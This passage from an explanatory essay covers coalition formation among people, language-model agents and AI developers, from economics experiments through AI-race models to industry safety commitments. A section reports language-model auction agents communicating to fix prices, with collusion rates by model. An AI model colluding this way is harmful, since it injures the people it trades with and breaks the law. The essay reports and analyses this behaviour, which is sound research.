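where $Q$ is the quality of the result, $L$ the delay, $R$ the risk of errors or unsafe actions, $D$ the duplicated work, and $c_i$ the price of using agent $i$. The weights $\lambda$ reflect how much the owner minds each problem. Suppose two agents achieve a quality of 0.80 at a total cost of 0.25, and a third would raise the quality to 0.85 and the cost to 0.35. The system would leave the third agent out, because including it would lower the net value from 0.55 to 0.50.

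A team that is best for the task may still be hard to keep together. Yang and Zhu assume there is only one task, so an organisation that leaves the team earns nothing and will accept any payment that covers its costs. If other clinics also needed help, the organisation that can both interpret scans and make diagnoses could ask for a much larger share of the 3.74.

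## Which groups AI agents form when they choose

In the experiments above, the designers chose each agent's partners. Agents that choose their own partners may form quite different groups, and not necessarily the most productive ones. People often fail to form the most productive groups. Economists have long run coalition experiments in which people play for real money, and the results are a useful baseline for comparison with AI agents.

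### How people choose

In *Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game* (Okada and Riedl, 1999), one person in a group of three proposed either a pair or a coalition of all three, and the others could accept or refuse. A pair always earned less than all three together, by 6.7% to 30%, and the person left out got nothing. Even so, a large majority of proposers chose a pair. Their choices wasted 5% to 20% of the possible earnings and excluded between a sixth and almost a third of the participants. Since each pair leaves out one person in three, the highest exclusion rate means that nearly every group formed a pair.

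Okada and Riedl explain this by a mixture of selfishness and fairness. People turn down offers they consider unfair, even when refusing costs them money. A selfish proposer expects this and has to offer each partner a decent share, so a second partner's share can be larger than what that partner adds, as in the three-lab game. The published version, Okada and Riedl (2005), reports that proposers mostly chose the inefficient pair when its value was relatively high.

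Giving one person the right to propose might itself encourage exclusion. In *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, Shinoda and Funaki (2025) let anyone make an offer at any time. In their experiment, 360 students at a Japanese university bargained in groups of three, with five minutes for each game. An offer took effect once everyone it included had accepted it. All three players together could share 120, a player alone got nothing, and the amounts that pairs could share varied over ten games.

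| Game | A and B | A and C | B and C | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 120 | 100 | 90, 70, 50 or 30 | Empty |
| 5 | 100 | 90 | 70 | Empty |
| 6 and 7 | 100 | 90 | 50 or 30 | Not empty |
| 8 and 9 | 90 | 70 | 50 or 30 | Not empty |
| 10 | 70 | 50 | 30 | Not empty |

All three players joined in 367 of the 1,200 rounds of bargaining, or 31%. They did so more often when the core wasn't empty, and more often still as the core grew. In game 10, almost every group formed the grand coalition. That is also the only game in which no pair has more per head than the grand coalition, which is the condition Ray and Vohra derived for patient bargainers. A and B have 35 each as a pair in game 10, compared with 40 each if all three join. In games 6 to 9 the core isn't empty either, but A and B have 45 or 50 each as a pair. The condition therefore holds only in the one game where people almost always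 included everyone, though a single game is weak evidence.

In games 1 to 4, A and B earn 120 by themselves, as much as all three together, so leaving C out hurts C but doesn't reduce the total. People reached an efficient outcome more often than they formed the grand coalition, so the 31% is not an efficiency rate.

In half of the sessions, players could also send messages that their whole group could read. Groups with messaging formed the grand coalition more often, especially when the same three people stayed together for all ten games. This gives some support to Krier's hope that easy communication leads more people to join, but nobody in the experiment could arrange a deal in private.

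When all three players joined, the most common division was an equal one (148 of 367 cases), even though A was always in a stronger position than C. Groups sometimes accepted a division that a pair could have beaten by leaving and splitting its own worth equally. The pair they overlooked was usually B and C, the least valuable one.

Nash, Nagel and colleagues (2012), in *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games*, had used the same ten games with a different procedure. Players could vote to hand their power to one member of the group, who then divided the earnings, and the others couldn't refuse. The procedure promoted efficiency quite well, as one would expect when the chosen player doesn't have to pay for anyone's agreement. It could have led to very unequal shares, but the players met repeatedly and tended to vote out anyone who had been selfish. Over all rounds,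 an equal division was the best prediction for about 80% of groups.

In other experiments, people also often failed to form the stable or efficient groups. Collins and Etemadidavan (2022), in *Humans and the core partition*, ran 62 trials of a glove game, where players gain by matching left gloves with right ones. Players formed coalitions that belong to a core-stable structure in about 42% of games. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* tested a situation closer to the environmental treaties. As the theory of small treaties predicts, few players joined a coalition if its rules made members do whatever was best for all the members together.

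### Hedonic games and Nash stability

The most detailed study of how language models choose partners treats the choice as a hedonic game, in which each party cares only about who is in its own group. A fixed rule, such as an equal split, usually determines what each member gets, so nobody can attract a partner by offering a bigger share.

A coalition structure is Nash-stable if no party would rather be alone or in another existing group, whether or not that group would accept it. Individual stability is weaker because it only considers moves that leave no member of the receiving group worse off. A structure is core-stable if no set of parties could all do better by leaving together.

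A grouping can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Suppose the three labs split their earnings equally and the bonus is 0.2. The grand coalition pays 0.4 each and is Nash-stable, because a lab that leaves alone gets nothing. It isn't core-stable, because A and B could leave together and get 0.5 each. That pair is core-stable but not Nash-stable, because C would rather join for 0.4 than stay alone for nothing. The pair is also individually stable, because A and B would lose by admitting C. Testing only for Nash stability would lead us to predict the grand coalition, but Okada and Riedl's proposers usually avoided it.

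### Six agents choosing their groups

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, gave six agents a question to answer and let them regroup before answering. They define the worth of a group $S$ as

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \max_{i \in S} c_{ij} \; - \; 0.15\,|S|^{1.3},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s score, between 0 and 1, on skill $j$, and $d$ is the number of skills. A group is as good at each skill as its best member. The last term is the cost of coordination, which rises faster than the number of members. Everyone in the group gets an equal share of $v(S)$.

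Guo and colleagues illustrate the formula with three agents, each strong in a different skill. Agents 1 and 2 are worth 0.21 as a pair, but all three together are worth 0.07, so they conclude that adding the third agent takes away more value than it adds. They don't work out what each agent would earn alone, and those values change what the example shows.

| Coalition structure | What each agent gets | Total |
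|---|---|---|
| All three together | 0.02 each | 0.07 |
| 1 and 2 together, 3 alone | 0.10 each for the pair, 0.34 for agent 3 | 0.54 |
| All apart | 0.31, 0.30 and 0.34 | 0.95 |

The pair is better than the grand coalition, but staying apart is far better than either.

This would happen with any set of skills. When two groups merge, their best score on each skill is the higher of the two groups' best scores, which can't be more than the sum of them. The cost of coordination for the merged group is higher than the two groups' separate costs added together. So for any two groups with no member in common,

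$$v(S \cup T) < v(S) + v(T).$$

Under this formula, every merger lowers the total, so the efficient structure is always the one with every agent alone, regardless of what the agents choose.

Guo and colleagues also add up the groups' worths in this way, in their proof that agents will eventually reach a stable structure. It is still reasonable to object to the sum, because all the groups answer the same question, and someone who needs only one good answer gains little from six.

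An agent can still gain by joining another at the other's expense. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues consider a strong agent and a weak one with a single skill. They are worth 0.85 and 0.25 alone, but 0.63 together, or about 0.32 each. The weak agent gains by joining and the strong one then gains by leaving, so no structure is Nash-stable. Guo and colleagues say this problem doesn't arise among their six agents, which have three skills each. By their formula that is true, but only because none of the six would gain by joining anyone. Each would earn between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.19 in a pair, and less in any larger group. In total, the six earn 3.29 alone and 1.10 in the best split into three pairs, and they lose 0.78 as a single group.

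### What the agents did

Two of the agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each round, the agents saw the current groups and said whether they wanted to switch groups, and one agent could move. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move, or after 30 rounds. Guo and colleagues ran 400 episodes under each of six conditions, 2,400 in all.

| How the groups formed | Nash-stable | Accuracy of answers | Same choice when asked again |
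|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% | 58% | – |
| Each agent joined the group with the most per head | 52.1% | 69% | 71% |
| Agents stated a preference directly | 41.8% | 72% | 64% |
| Agents reasoned step by step first | 58.4% | 75% | 74% |
| Agents reasoned several times and took the majority answer | 62.7% | 77% | 79% |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 81% | 86% |

Guo and colleagues designed a prompt called Coalition-of-Thought. It instructs an agent to list what each member contributes, look for gaps and overlaps in their skills, estimate how well each group would do, consider the effort of coordinating, and only then state a preference. The prompt raised the stability rate by almost 15 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

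With this prompt, the agents finished in 2.8 groups on average, with about two members each. That is hard to reconcile with a stability rate of 73.2%, because the only Nash-stable structure under the formula has six groups of one. Every other structure has at least one group, so an average of 2.8 means that at most 36% of episodes ended with everyone alone. In at least half of the episodes counted as stable, then, some agent would have earned more by leaving its group.

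Guo and colleagues checked whether a structure was stable by asking each agent three times whether it would prefer any other group and taking the majority answer, not by using the formula. In one episode, a lone agent joined two others because it estimated that the group would better cover the skills needed for the question, at 0.83 instead of 0.72. By the formula, the move cut its payoff from 0.57 to 0.04, but Guo and colleagues count the episode as a success because no agent wanted to move at the end.

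The agent seems to have considered the quality of the group's answer rather than its own share after costs. The prompt asks agents to assess the cost of coordination themselves, and they may have thought it was much lower than the formula gives. They are unlikely to have missed the difference between the options because it was too small. It was more than 0.3, and Guo and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 and Claude 3 can reliably tell two options apart when the difference is about 0.15, and Llama 3 when it is 0.22.

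### Why a stable structure may not be a good one

A stability rate of 73.2% means that in 73.2% of episodes, no agent said it wanted to move. Agents that always said they wanted to stay would score 100%, whatever groups they were in. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that consistently prefers a worse group still contributes to stability. They find that stability depends mostly on whether agents give the same answer when asked again. With their prompt, agents did so 86% of the time, up from 64%.

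They also derive a minimum stability rate from this. An episode involves about five close decisions, on which agents are consistent 86% of the time, and ten easy ones, on which they are consistent 98% of the time. If consistent agents reach a stable structure 90% of the time, the rate should be at least

$$0.86^5 \times 0.98^{10} \times 0.90 \approx 0.35.$$

The observed rate is twice that, but the 90% comes from the same experiment. The theory alone guarantees only 38%, which would lower the minimum to about 15%, so the result is a weak test of the theory.

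The most stable groups didn't give the most accurate answers. When all the agents ran on Claude, 81.2% of episodes were stable and 74% of answers were right. With a mix of models, 73.2% of episodes were stable and 81% of answers were right. When Guo and colleagues doubled the multiplier in the coordination cost formula from 0.10 to 0.20, stability rose from 70.1% to 74.8%, but accuracy fell from 83% to 76% and the average group shrank from 2.4 members to 1.8. Stability fell as agents were added, from 82.3% with four to 57.2% with ten.

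Accuracy also differs from total worth because it leaves out the resources used for coordination. If the agents' owner needs one right answer and coordination uses few resources, the agents may have been right to join, in which case the formula should not have discouraged it. But none of the six conditions kept all the agents apart, so the accuracy figures don't show whether choosing partners was better than working alone.

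### Newer models, free-riding and collusion

The 2024 models in that experiment were perhaps too willing to join. More recent models look less cooperative, at least in games where they can't choose partners. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, whether or not they reason before answering. Tewolde and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. An agent that plays this way would probably stay alone in the free-rider game, and if all three agents did so, each would get 6 instead of 12.

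Models do cooperate in some settings where they benefit from it. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes agents that communicated during an auction game and worked together to avoid competition. Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The table gives the share of games that scored 7 or more, for some of the models tested.

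| Model | Games scoring 7 or more |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% |
| o4-mini | 62% |
| o3 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4, without reasoning | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26% |
| Grok 3, without reasoning | 19% |

DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, colluded far more often than DeepSeek V3, which doesn't. This may still fit the finding that better reasoners cooperate less, because a model that is good at working out its best strategy might well defect in a one-off game but join a cartel when it can talk to the other members. The exact rates may be unreliable, because the model that did the scoring was also one of the players.

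Agents that fix prices are a bloc, since the people they trade with aren't part of the deal. As with the three-firm cartel, a high rate of cooperation among agents can therefore harm everyone else.

### Coalitions around a shared position

Sometimes negotiators have no money to divide and must agree on a policy or a text. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) use language-model agents to simulate talks between political parties. They describe such talks as driven by both deep ideological convictions and policy goals. Money rarely persuades a party to give up a conviction, so the payoffs aren't fully transferable.

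A mediator can help by looking for a position that several parties would accept. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) describes one for groups writing a document together, such as a community's constitution. Everyone starts alone with their own ideal version of the document. The mediator picks two coalitions and suggests a compromise between them, giving more weight to the larger one. In the simplest version of the process, each member accepts if the compromise is closer to their ideal than the status quo is, and those who accept form a new coalition. The process stops when one coalition reaches a set size, which can be anything up to full consensus. The simulations used a simple majority, and the agents settled on documents that a majority preferred to the status quo.

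The choice of threshold strongly affects which group forms. Suppose a club charges no fee, and its three members would ideally like fees of 2, 4 and 9. The mediator first suggests a fee of 3 to the two members who want the lowest fees. Both prefer that to no fee, and since they are a majority, the process stops with a bloc of two.

If the club required everyone to agree, the mediator would next suggest 5, the weighted average of 3, 3 and 9. The member who wants 2 would refuse, because 2 is closer to 0 (no fee) than to 5. The other two would accept and form a new coalition without that member, if the rules let them leave separately. The club would again have a bloc of two, even though all three members would prefer a fee of 3 to no fee.

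## Whether an AI developer gains by staying outside an agreement

A developer that stays outside an agreement may gain or lose from it, depending on what the members agree to do. If they slow down, the outsider can win customers and may also be safer. If they pool computing power or research, they get ahead of the outsider and take its customers.

In the free-rider game and the small environmental treaties, outsiders benefit from the agreement, so parties often prefer to stay out. When an agreement harms outsiders, they usually want to join, and whether they can depends on whether the members will admit them.

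### Pooling research

Suppose four labs sell similar AI services. They can form alliances that share research, but members still compete for customers. A lab's cost per unit falls by 1 for each lab in its alliance, and the market price falls by 1 for each unit sold. If every lab chooses the output that is best for it given what the others sell, a lab in an alliance of $s_i$ sells

$$q_i = \frac{M}{n+1} + s_i - \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_k s_k^2$$

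and earns $q_i^2$. Here $n$ is the number of labs, $M$ measures the size of the market, and the sum runs over all the alliances. The table takes $M = 20$.

| Alliances | Profit of each lab | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 23.0 | 92.2 |
| Three together, one alone | 25.0 for each of the three, 9.0 for the loner | 84.0 |
| Two pairs | 19.4 | 77.4 |
| One pair, two alone | 23.0 for each of the pair, 14.4 for each loner | 75.0 |
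| All apart | 17.6 | 70.6 |

When three labs form an alliance, the fourth lab's profit falls from 17.6 to 9. It would earn 23 by joining, so if the alliance has to accept anyone who applies, all four labs end up in it. But the three members earn 25 each without the fourth lab and 23 with it, because joining would make the fourth lab a stronger competitor. If the members control who joins, they will keep it out.

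The fourth lab could pay the other three to let it join. Its profit would rise by 14 and theirs would fall by about 5.9 in total, so any fee between those amounts would leave all four labs better off. The grand coalition can therefore form if the labs can pay one another, as Coase's argument implies.

With more labs, those left out can form a bloc of their own. If two alliances form and the first has $s$ members, each of them does best when

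$$s = \frac{3n+1}{4},$$

rounded to a whole number. As long as the market is large enough for every lab to keep selling, eight labs form alliances of six and two, and twelve form alliances of nine and three. An agreement to pool research can therefore produce two unequal blocs, even though every excluded lab would rather be in the larger one.

An agreement to slow down could attract members by letting them share computing. In the free-rider game, a party gains 4 by leaving, so members would stay if the shared computing were worth more than 4 to each of them and outsiders couldn't use it. However, the extra computing could also help members develop dangerous systems faster, which the agreement is meant to prevent.

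### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Rival firms may slow down even without a binding agreement if they all fear the same disaster. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two firms would do this. At any time, each firm can set its AI development speed anywhere from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability, $A_i$, is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1.

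There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disaster arrives, so a hazard of 0.02 a year means roughly a 2% chance each year. It can rise as the leading firm gets further above the threshold. Before any disaster, firm $i$ earns profit at the rate

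$$e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j},$$

where $j$ is its rival. The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate $\beta$. The model assumes that $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, so both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and with the threshold. They can both race, or they can both pace, which means advancing at speed $g$ so that neither ever goes above the threshold. If $r$ is the rate at which they discount future profits, the values of pacing and racing for each firm, relative to its current profit, are

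$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is worth under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. Comparing the two values shows that pacing is at least as good as racing when

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

If $g = 0.5$ and $\alpha - \beta = 0.04$, the cutoff is 0.02.

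Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing can also be an equilibrium exactly when this condition holds. Below the cutoff, either firm could get at least $R$ by racing forever, whatever its rival did, so neither would agree to pace. Racing remains an equilibrium up to a higher cutoff, $(1-g)\alpha$. If both firms slow down, each loses some of its own growth but is harmed less by its rival's growth. A firm that slows down alone loses the same growth without reducing the harm from its rival, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the danger is greater.

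The next table uses invented values of $\alpha = 0.10$, $\beta = 0.06$ and $r = 0.08$, with $g$ still at 0.5. The higher cutoff is then 0.05.

| Effective hazard | Value of both pacing | Value of both racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.7 | 20.0 | Racing |
| 0.03 | 16.7 | 14.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.06 | 16.7 | 10.0 | Pacing |

In the middle row, both firms would prefer to pace but may still race. A firm that is slightly ahead could wait at the threshold for its rival to catch up, but if the rival then kept racing, the leader would have lost its advantage and gained only a short period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that tries this gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once.

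These results compare two strategies, and the firms may have others. For example, in some equilibria the firms respond to past conduct and take turns making risky advances, which gives both of them more than pacing does. But if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough, every equilibrium that starts from a tie at the threshold is a permanent race.

Even firms that are willing to pace may race if safety research is too far behind. Suppose the hazard is 0.03 whenever the leader is above the threshold. Two tied firms with the values given earlier would pause for up to 3.4 years while safety research caught up, but they would do better to keep racing if catching up would take longer. An agreement to pace may therefore have to begin before capabilities get too far ahead of safety research.

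Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.02 to 0.008 and the upper cutoff from 0.05 to 0.02. A constant hazard of 0.03 is then high enough to rule out the racing equilibrium. Greater patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, because a patient firm cares more about the later, more dangerous years of a race.

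The firms care about disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### Capabilities that a rival can't see

So far, we have assumed that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately, so if one speeds up, the other responds before it falls behind. But a lab may have a much better model internally than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag of $L$ between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the new capability is hidden from the rival, earns no money and poses no risk.

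A firm that secretly races for the whole detection lag $L$ builds a lead of $(1-g)L$. The lead remains even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out, because both then advance at full speed. With a constant hazard and the same values as before, the formula gives the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium.

| Hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.022 | 1.1 years |
| 0.025 | 2.9 years |
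| 0.03 | 6.3 years |
| 0.04 | 16.2 years |
| 0.05 or more | Any lag |

The lag in detecting cheating matters most when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. An outside evaluator with access to a lab's unreleased models could shorten this lag. Firms might therefore want an evaluator in their own labs as well as in their rivals', because rivals who can see that a firm isn't cheating have less reason to race.

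### Adding a third firm

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it doesn't cover the case where two firms form a bloc while a third races. The firms also don't sign an agreement, and they pace only while it is in their interest.

Suppose firms A and B have agreed to pace, and a third firm, C, can join them or race. The values above still apply, and each firm's profit depends on the average progress of its two rivals. C's better choice depends on where the danger comes from. It might come only from the most advanced system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, with a hazard of 0.03 whenever any firm is above the threshold. Or each racing firm might add its own hazard of 0.03.

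| Who races | Danger from the most advanced system | Danger from every racer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.7 each | 16.7 each |
| Only C | 25.0 for C, 9.5 each for A and B | 25.0 for C, 9.5 each for A and B |
| All three | 14.3 each | 7.7 each |

In both cases, C gains by racing if A and B keep pacing. But if only the most advanced system is dangerous, A and B get no safety from pacing while C races. They can raise their own payoffs from 9.5 to 14.3 by racing too. If C expects this, it will join the agreement, because its payoff is 16.7 if it joins and 14.3 if all three race.

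If every racer adds danger, A and B do better to keep pacing, since they would get only 7.7 each in a three-way race. C can rely on this, so it stays out and gets 25. Developers outside a slowdown therefore have reason to free-ride if it makes the world safer without them. If it achieves nothing without them, its members have good reason to abandon it, and outsiders have more reason to join.

A developer that is far behind risks less by staying out. It poses no danger until it reaches the threshold, so the leading firms can keep pacing safely while it catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind always races, and it has a reason to hold back only once it has caught up.

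### A matchmaker for labs

An agreement can also combine pooling with safety. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an organisation that would pair labs to share computing, data and research, and charge a fee for each deal. "Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities for the harm they do to others. Each deal does harm by bringing the deployment of dangerous AI closer, and the fee would pay for safety research.

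Kapelko uses an earlier model by Tan in which labs may deploy AI even if they expect to lose by it. Suppose AI is worth $V$ if it is safe, which has a probability of 0.8. The first lab to deploy gets 80% of the value and pays a cost of 12, and the follower gets the other 20%. If the AI is unsafe, both lose 100. When $V$ is 40, the leader expects to lose

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 40 - 0.2 \times 100 - 12 = -6.4,$$

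while the follower expects to lose 13.6. Each would rather lead than follow, so they race, although both would do better if nobody deployed. With these numbers, this happens whenever $V$ is between 25 and 50, a range the model calls the Suicide Region. If safety research raised the chance of safe deployment to 0.96, the range would disappear.

The matchmaker needs labs to join voluntarily. Suppose two labs worth 40 each could become 10% more valuable by sharing, for a total gain of 8. If the fee is 2, each lab gains 3. Kapelko argues that labs would use the matchmaker as long as the fee is less than both the gain from sharing and the cost of arranging a deal themselves. Once two labs have met, they could save 1 each by making their next deal privately, but if the matchmaker then excluded them, they would lose their gains from all future deals. If there is one deal per period and labs value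 a payoff next period at 0.9 of the same payoff now, those future deals are worth 27 to each lab, so the threat of exclusion would be a strong deterrent.

A fee of 2 may be far too low to cover the harm, though. In Kapelko's formula, the fee should equal the increase in expected damage from the deal. Both the fee and the labs' gain are proportional to how much the deal speeds them up, so this cancels out of the comparison. The labs will pay the full fee only if their average value is greater than

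$$\frac{\ell(1-\pi)H}{\mu},$$

where $\pi$ is the chance that deployment is safe, $H$ is the loss if it isn't, $\ell$ is the rate at which safety research makes progress, and $\mu$ is the rate at which the labs' value grows. If five years of safety research gives the 0.8 chance of safety, $\ell$ is about 0.32. With $\mu$ at 0.1, the labs would have to be worth at least 64 each. Labs worth 40 would owe 12.9 for a deal that gains them 8. Kapelko expects large labs to gain much more than any reasonable fee, but this is least likely to be true when the potential disaster is worst.

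The joining condition also assigns staying out a payoff of zero. A third lab that refuses every deal could do much worse, because the other two would be more likely to deploy first. It might give up more than it directly gains from sharing to avoid falling behind. Every lab could then use the matchmaker even if they would all prefer that nobody did, so high participation wouldn't prove that the scheme was good for its members.

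The third lab would also benefit from the safety research without paying for it. Kapelko proves that the fees can eventually close the Suicide Region if deals continue and the research adds little to capabilities. But much safety research also helps make AI more capable. If too much of the funded work does this, safety won't catch up before the leading lab is ready to deploy, however many deals the matchmaker arranges. The third lab would then face a faster race with little extra safety, and would have more reason to join.

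### How people race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played companies in a race. In each round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The winner got a prize of 100, which the players split if they tied.

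A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Unlike the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a setback didn't affect the other player.

If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, the expected payoffs with a maximum risk of $p$ would be:

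| | Other player safe | Other player unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You are safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| You are unsafe | $121.6(1-p)$ | $68(1-p)$ |

A player does at least as well by matching a safe rival when $p$ is 0.515 or more, and by matching an unsafe rival when $p$ is 0.921 or less. Between these values, both players may be safe or both unsafe, much as firms in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range may pace or race.

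These thresholds no longer hold if players can change their behaviour during the race. Against someone who is always safe, a player can win by half a step by choosing unsafe development once and safe development from then on. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this carries only a 10% risk and raises the player's expected payoff from about 59 to about 99. Always being safe is therefore never an equilibrium at the three risk levels Fernández Domingos and Han tested. At 90%, the only equilibrium they found among four simple strategies is to start safe and then copy the other player's last choice.

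Excluding the first round, people in the experiment chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

The clearest pattern came from a later, exploratory analysis. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if their opponent had just done so. For example, a player who chose it half the time after a safe move by the opponent would choose it about 70% of the time after an unsafe one. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind made unsafe choices significantly more likely in only one version of the full analysis, and only when both players had been safe in the previous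 round.

A third developer shouldn't count on the members of a safety agreement to keep acting safely while it races. Many people in this experiment responded to unsafe behaviour by acting less safely themselves. But they couldn't talk or sign anything, and each had only one opponent. Members of a real agreement might show more restraint if they had promised each other to do so.

### Races with three to five companies

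Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, extended the race to as many as five companies, all played by language models. The prize and the risk of a setback work as before, and companies that tie for first place share the prize. If $k$ of $N$ companies are safe in a round, each safe one earns

$$\frac{4}{k + 1.5(N-k)} - 1,$$

and each unsafe one earns $6/(k + 1.5(N-k))$.

These rules make a safety agreement harder to sustain as the number of companies grows. The table extends the earlier thresholds to larger races, again assuming nine rounds in which each company is always safe or always unsafe.

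| Companies | All safe is an equilibrium if the maximum risk is at least | All unsafe is an equilibrium if the maximum risk is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.515 | 0.921 |
| 3 | 0.685 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.834 | 1 |

The more companies there are, the smaller each one's share of the prize if they all stay safe and tie, so each has more to gain by breaking away and winning it alone. With three or more companies, all of them being unsafe is an equilibrium whatever the maximum risk.

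Suppose two companies have agreed to be safe, the maximum risk is 60%, and a third is deciding whether to join. The third company's expected payoff is about 36 if it joins. If it stays out and is always unsafe while the other two remain safe, its expected payoff is about 46. If all three are unsafe from the start, it gets 18. But if the others switch to unsafe development one round later, the third company is half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, for an expected payoff of about 45. Retaliation doesn't deter it, because the others can't catch up. Hidden capabilities are a problem for pacing for the same reason.

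Pham and colleagues ran 180 races with three, four or five companies. In each race, a single model, either GPT-5-nano or GPT-5.4-nano, played every company. The table shows how often each model chose unsafe development.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

The two models behaved very differently under the same rules, and neither became steadily less safe as the number of companies rose. The maximum risk also had little effect. With three companies, GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 82% when it was 90%. Pham and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of group size, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and made the instructions longer.

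The models may not have understood the race well enough to respond to its incentives. Pham and colleagues tested this with a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 37% of questions about the current state of the race and 17% of those that required calculating an expected payoff. Larger models might do better. In the two-player version, Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost all the time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high.

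Instructions changed the models' behaviour much more than group size did. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about 84% of the time by default, but 3% of the time when its prompt described the company's executive as very cautious about risk. A developer whose rivals let AI agents make such decisions might learn more from the agents' instructions than from the rivals' incentives.

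## What AI developers have agreed, and who stayed out

AI developers have been making joint commitments since 2016. None of these created a coalition in the strict sense, because no court could hold members to their promises. These commitments are therefore good evidence of what rival developers will promise when they can leave with little consequence, but weaker evidence of what they would sign if somebody could enforce it.

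### Three agreements before 2026

In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes advice on using AI responsibly. It grew to about a hundred organisations, including many universities and charities. Members don't have to follow the advice. Baidu, the first Chinese company to join, left in 2020 and lost little more than the chance to take part in its discussions.

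Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. None of the six is Chinese. Members work together on safety research and tell one another about threats and weaknesses they find. The forum can't stop a member from releasing a model, but members have a small reason to stay because they would lose access to what the others share if they left.

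Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Zhipu, one of China's leading developers, also signed, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Each signatory promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

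The promise is less strict than it sounds because each company sets its own risk limit and judges whether it has kept to it. Suppose two companies each have a model with a 5% chance of causing some serious harm. If one has set its limit at 10% and the other at 1%, the first can release its model without breaking its promise, but the second can't. A company that abandoned its limit would damage its reputation but face no penalty.

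### The employees' statement and Amodei's plan

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of competing AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has a way to slow them all at once.

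The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They signed as individuals and took on no duties, so there was no agreement for a company to leave. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

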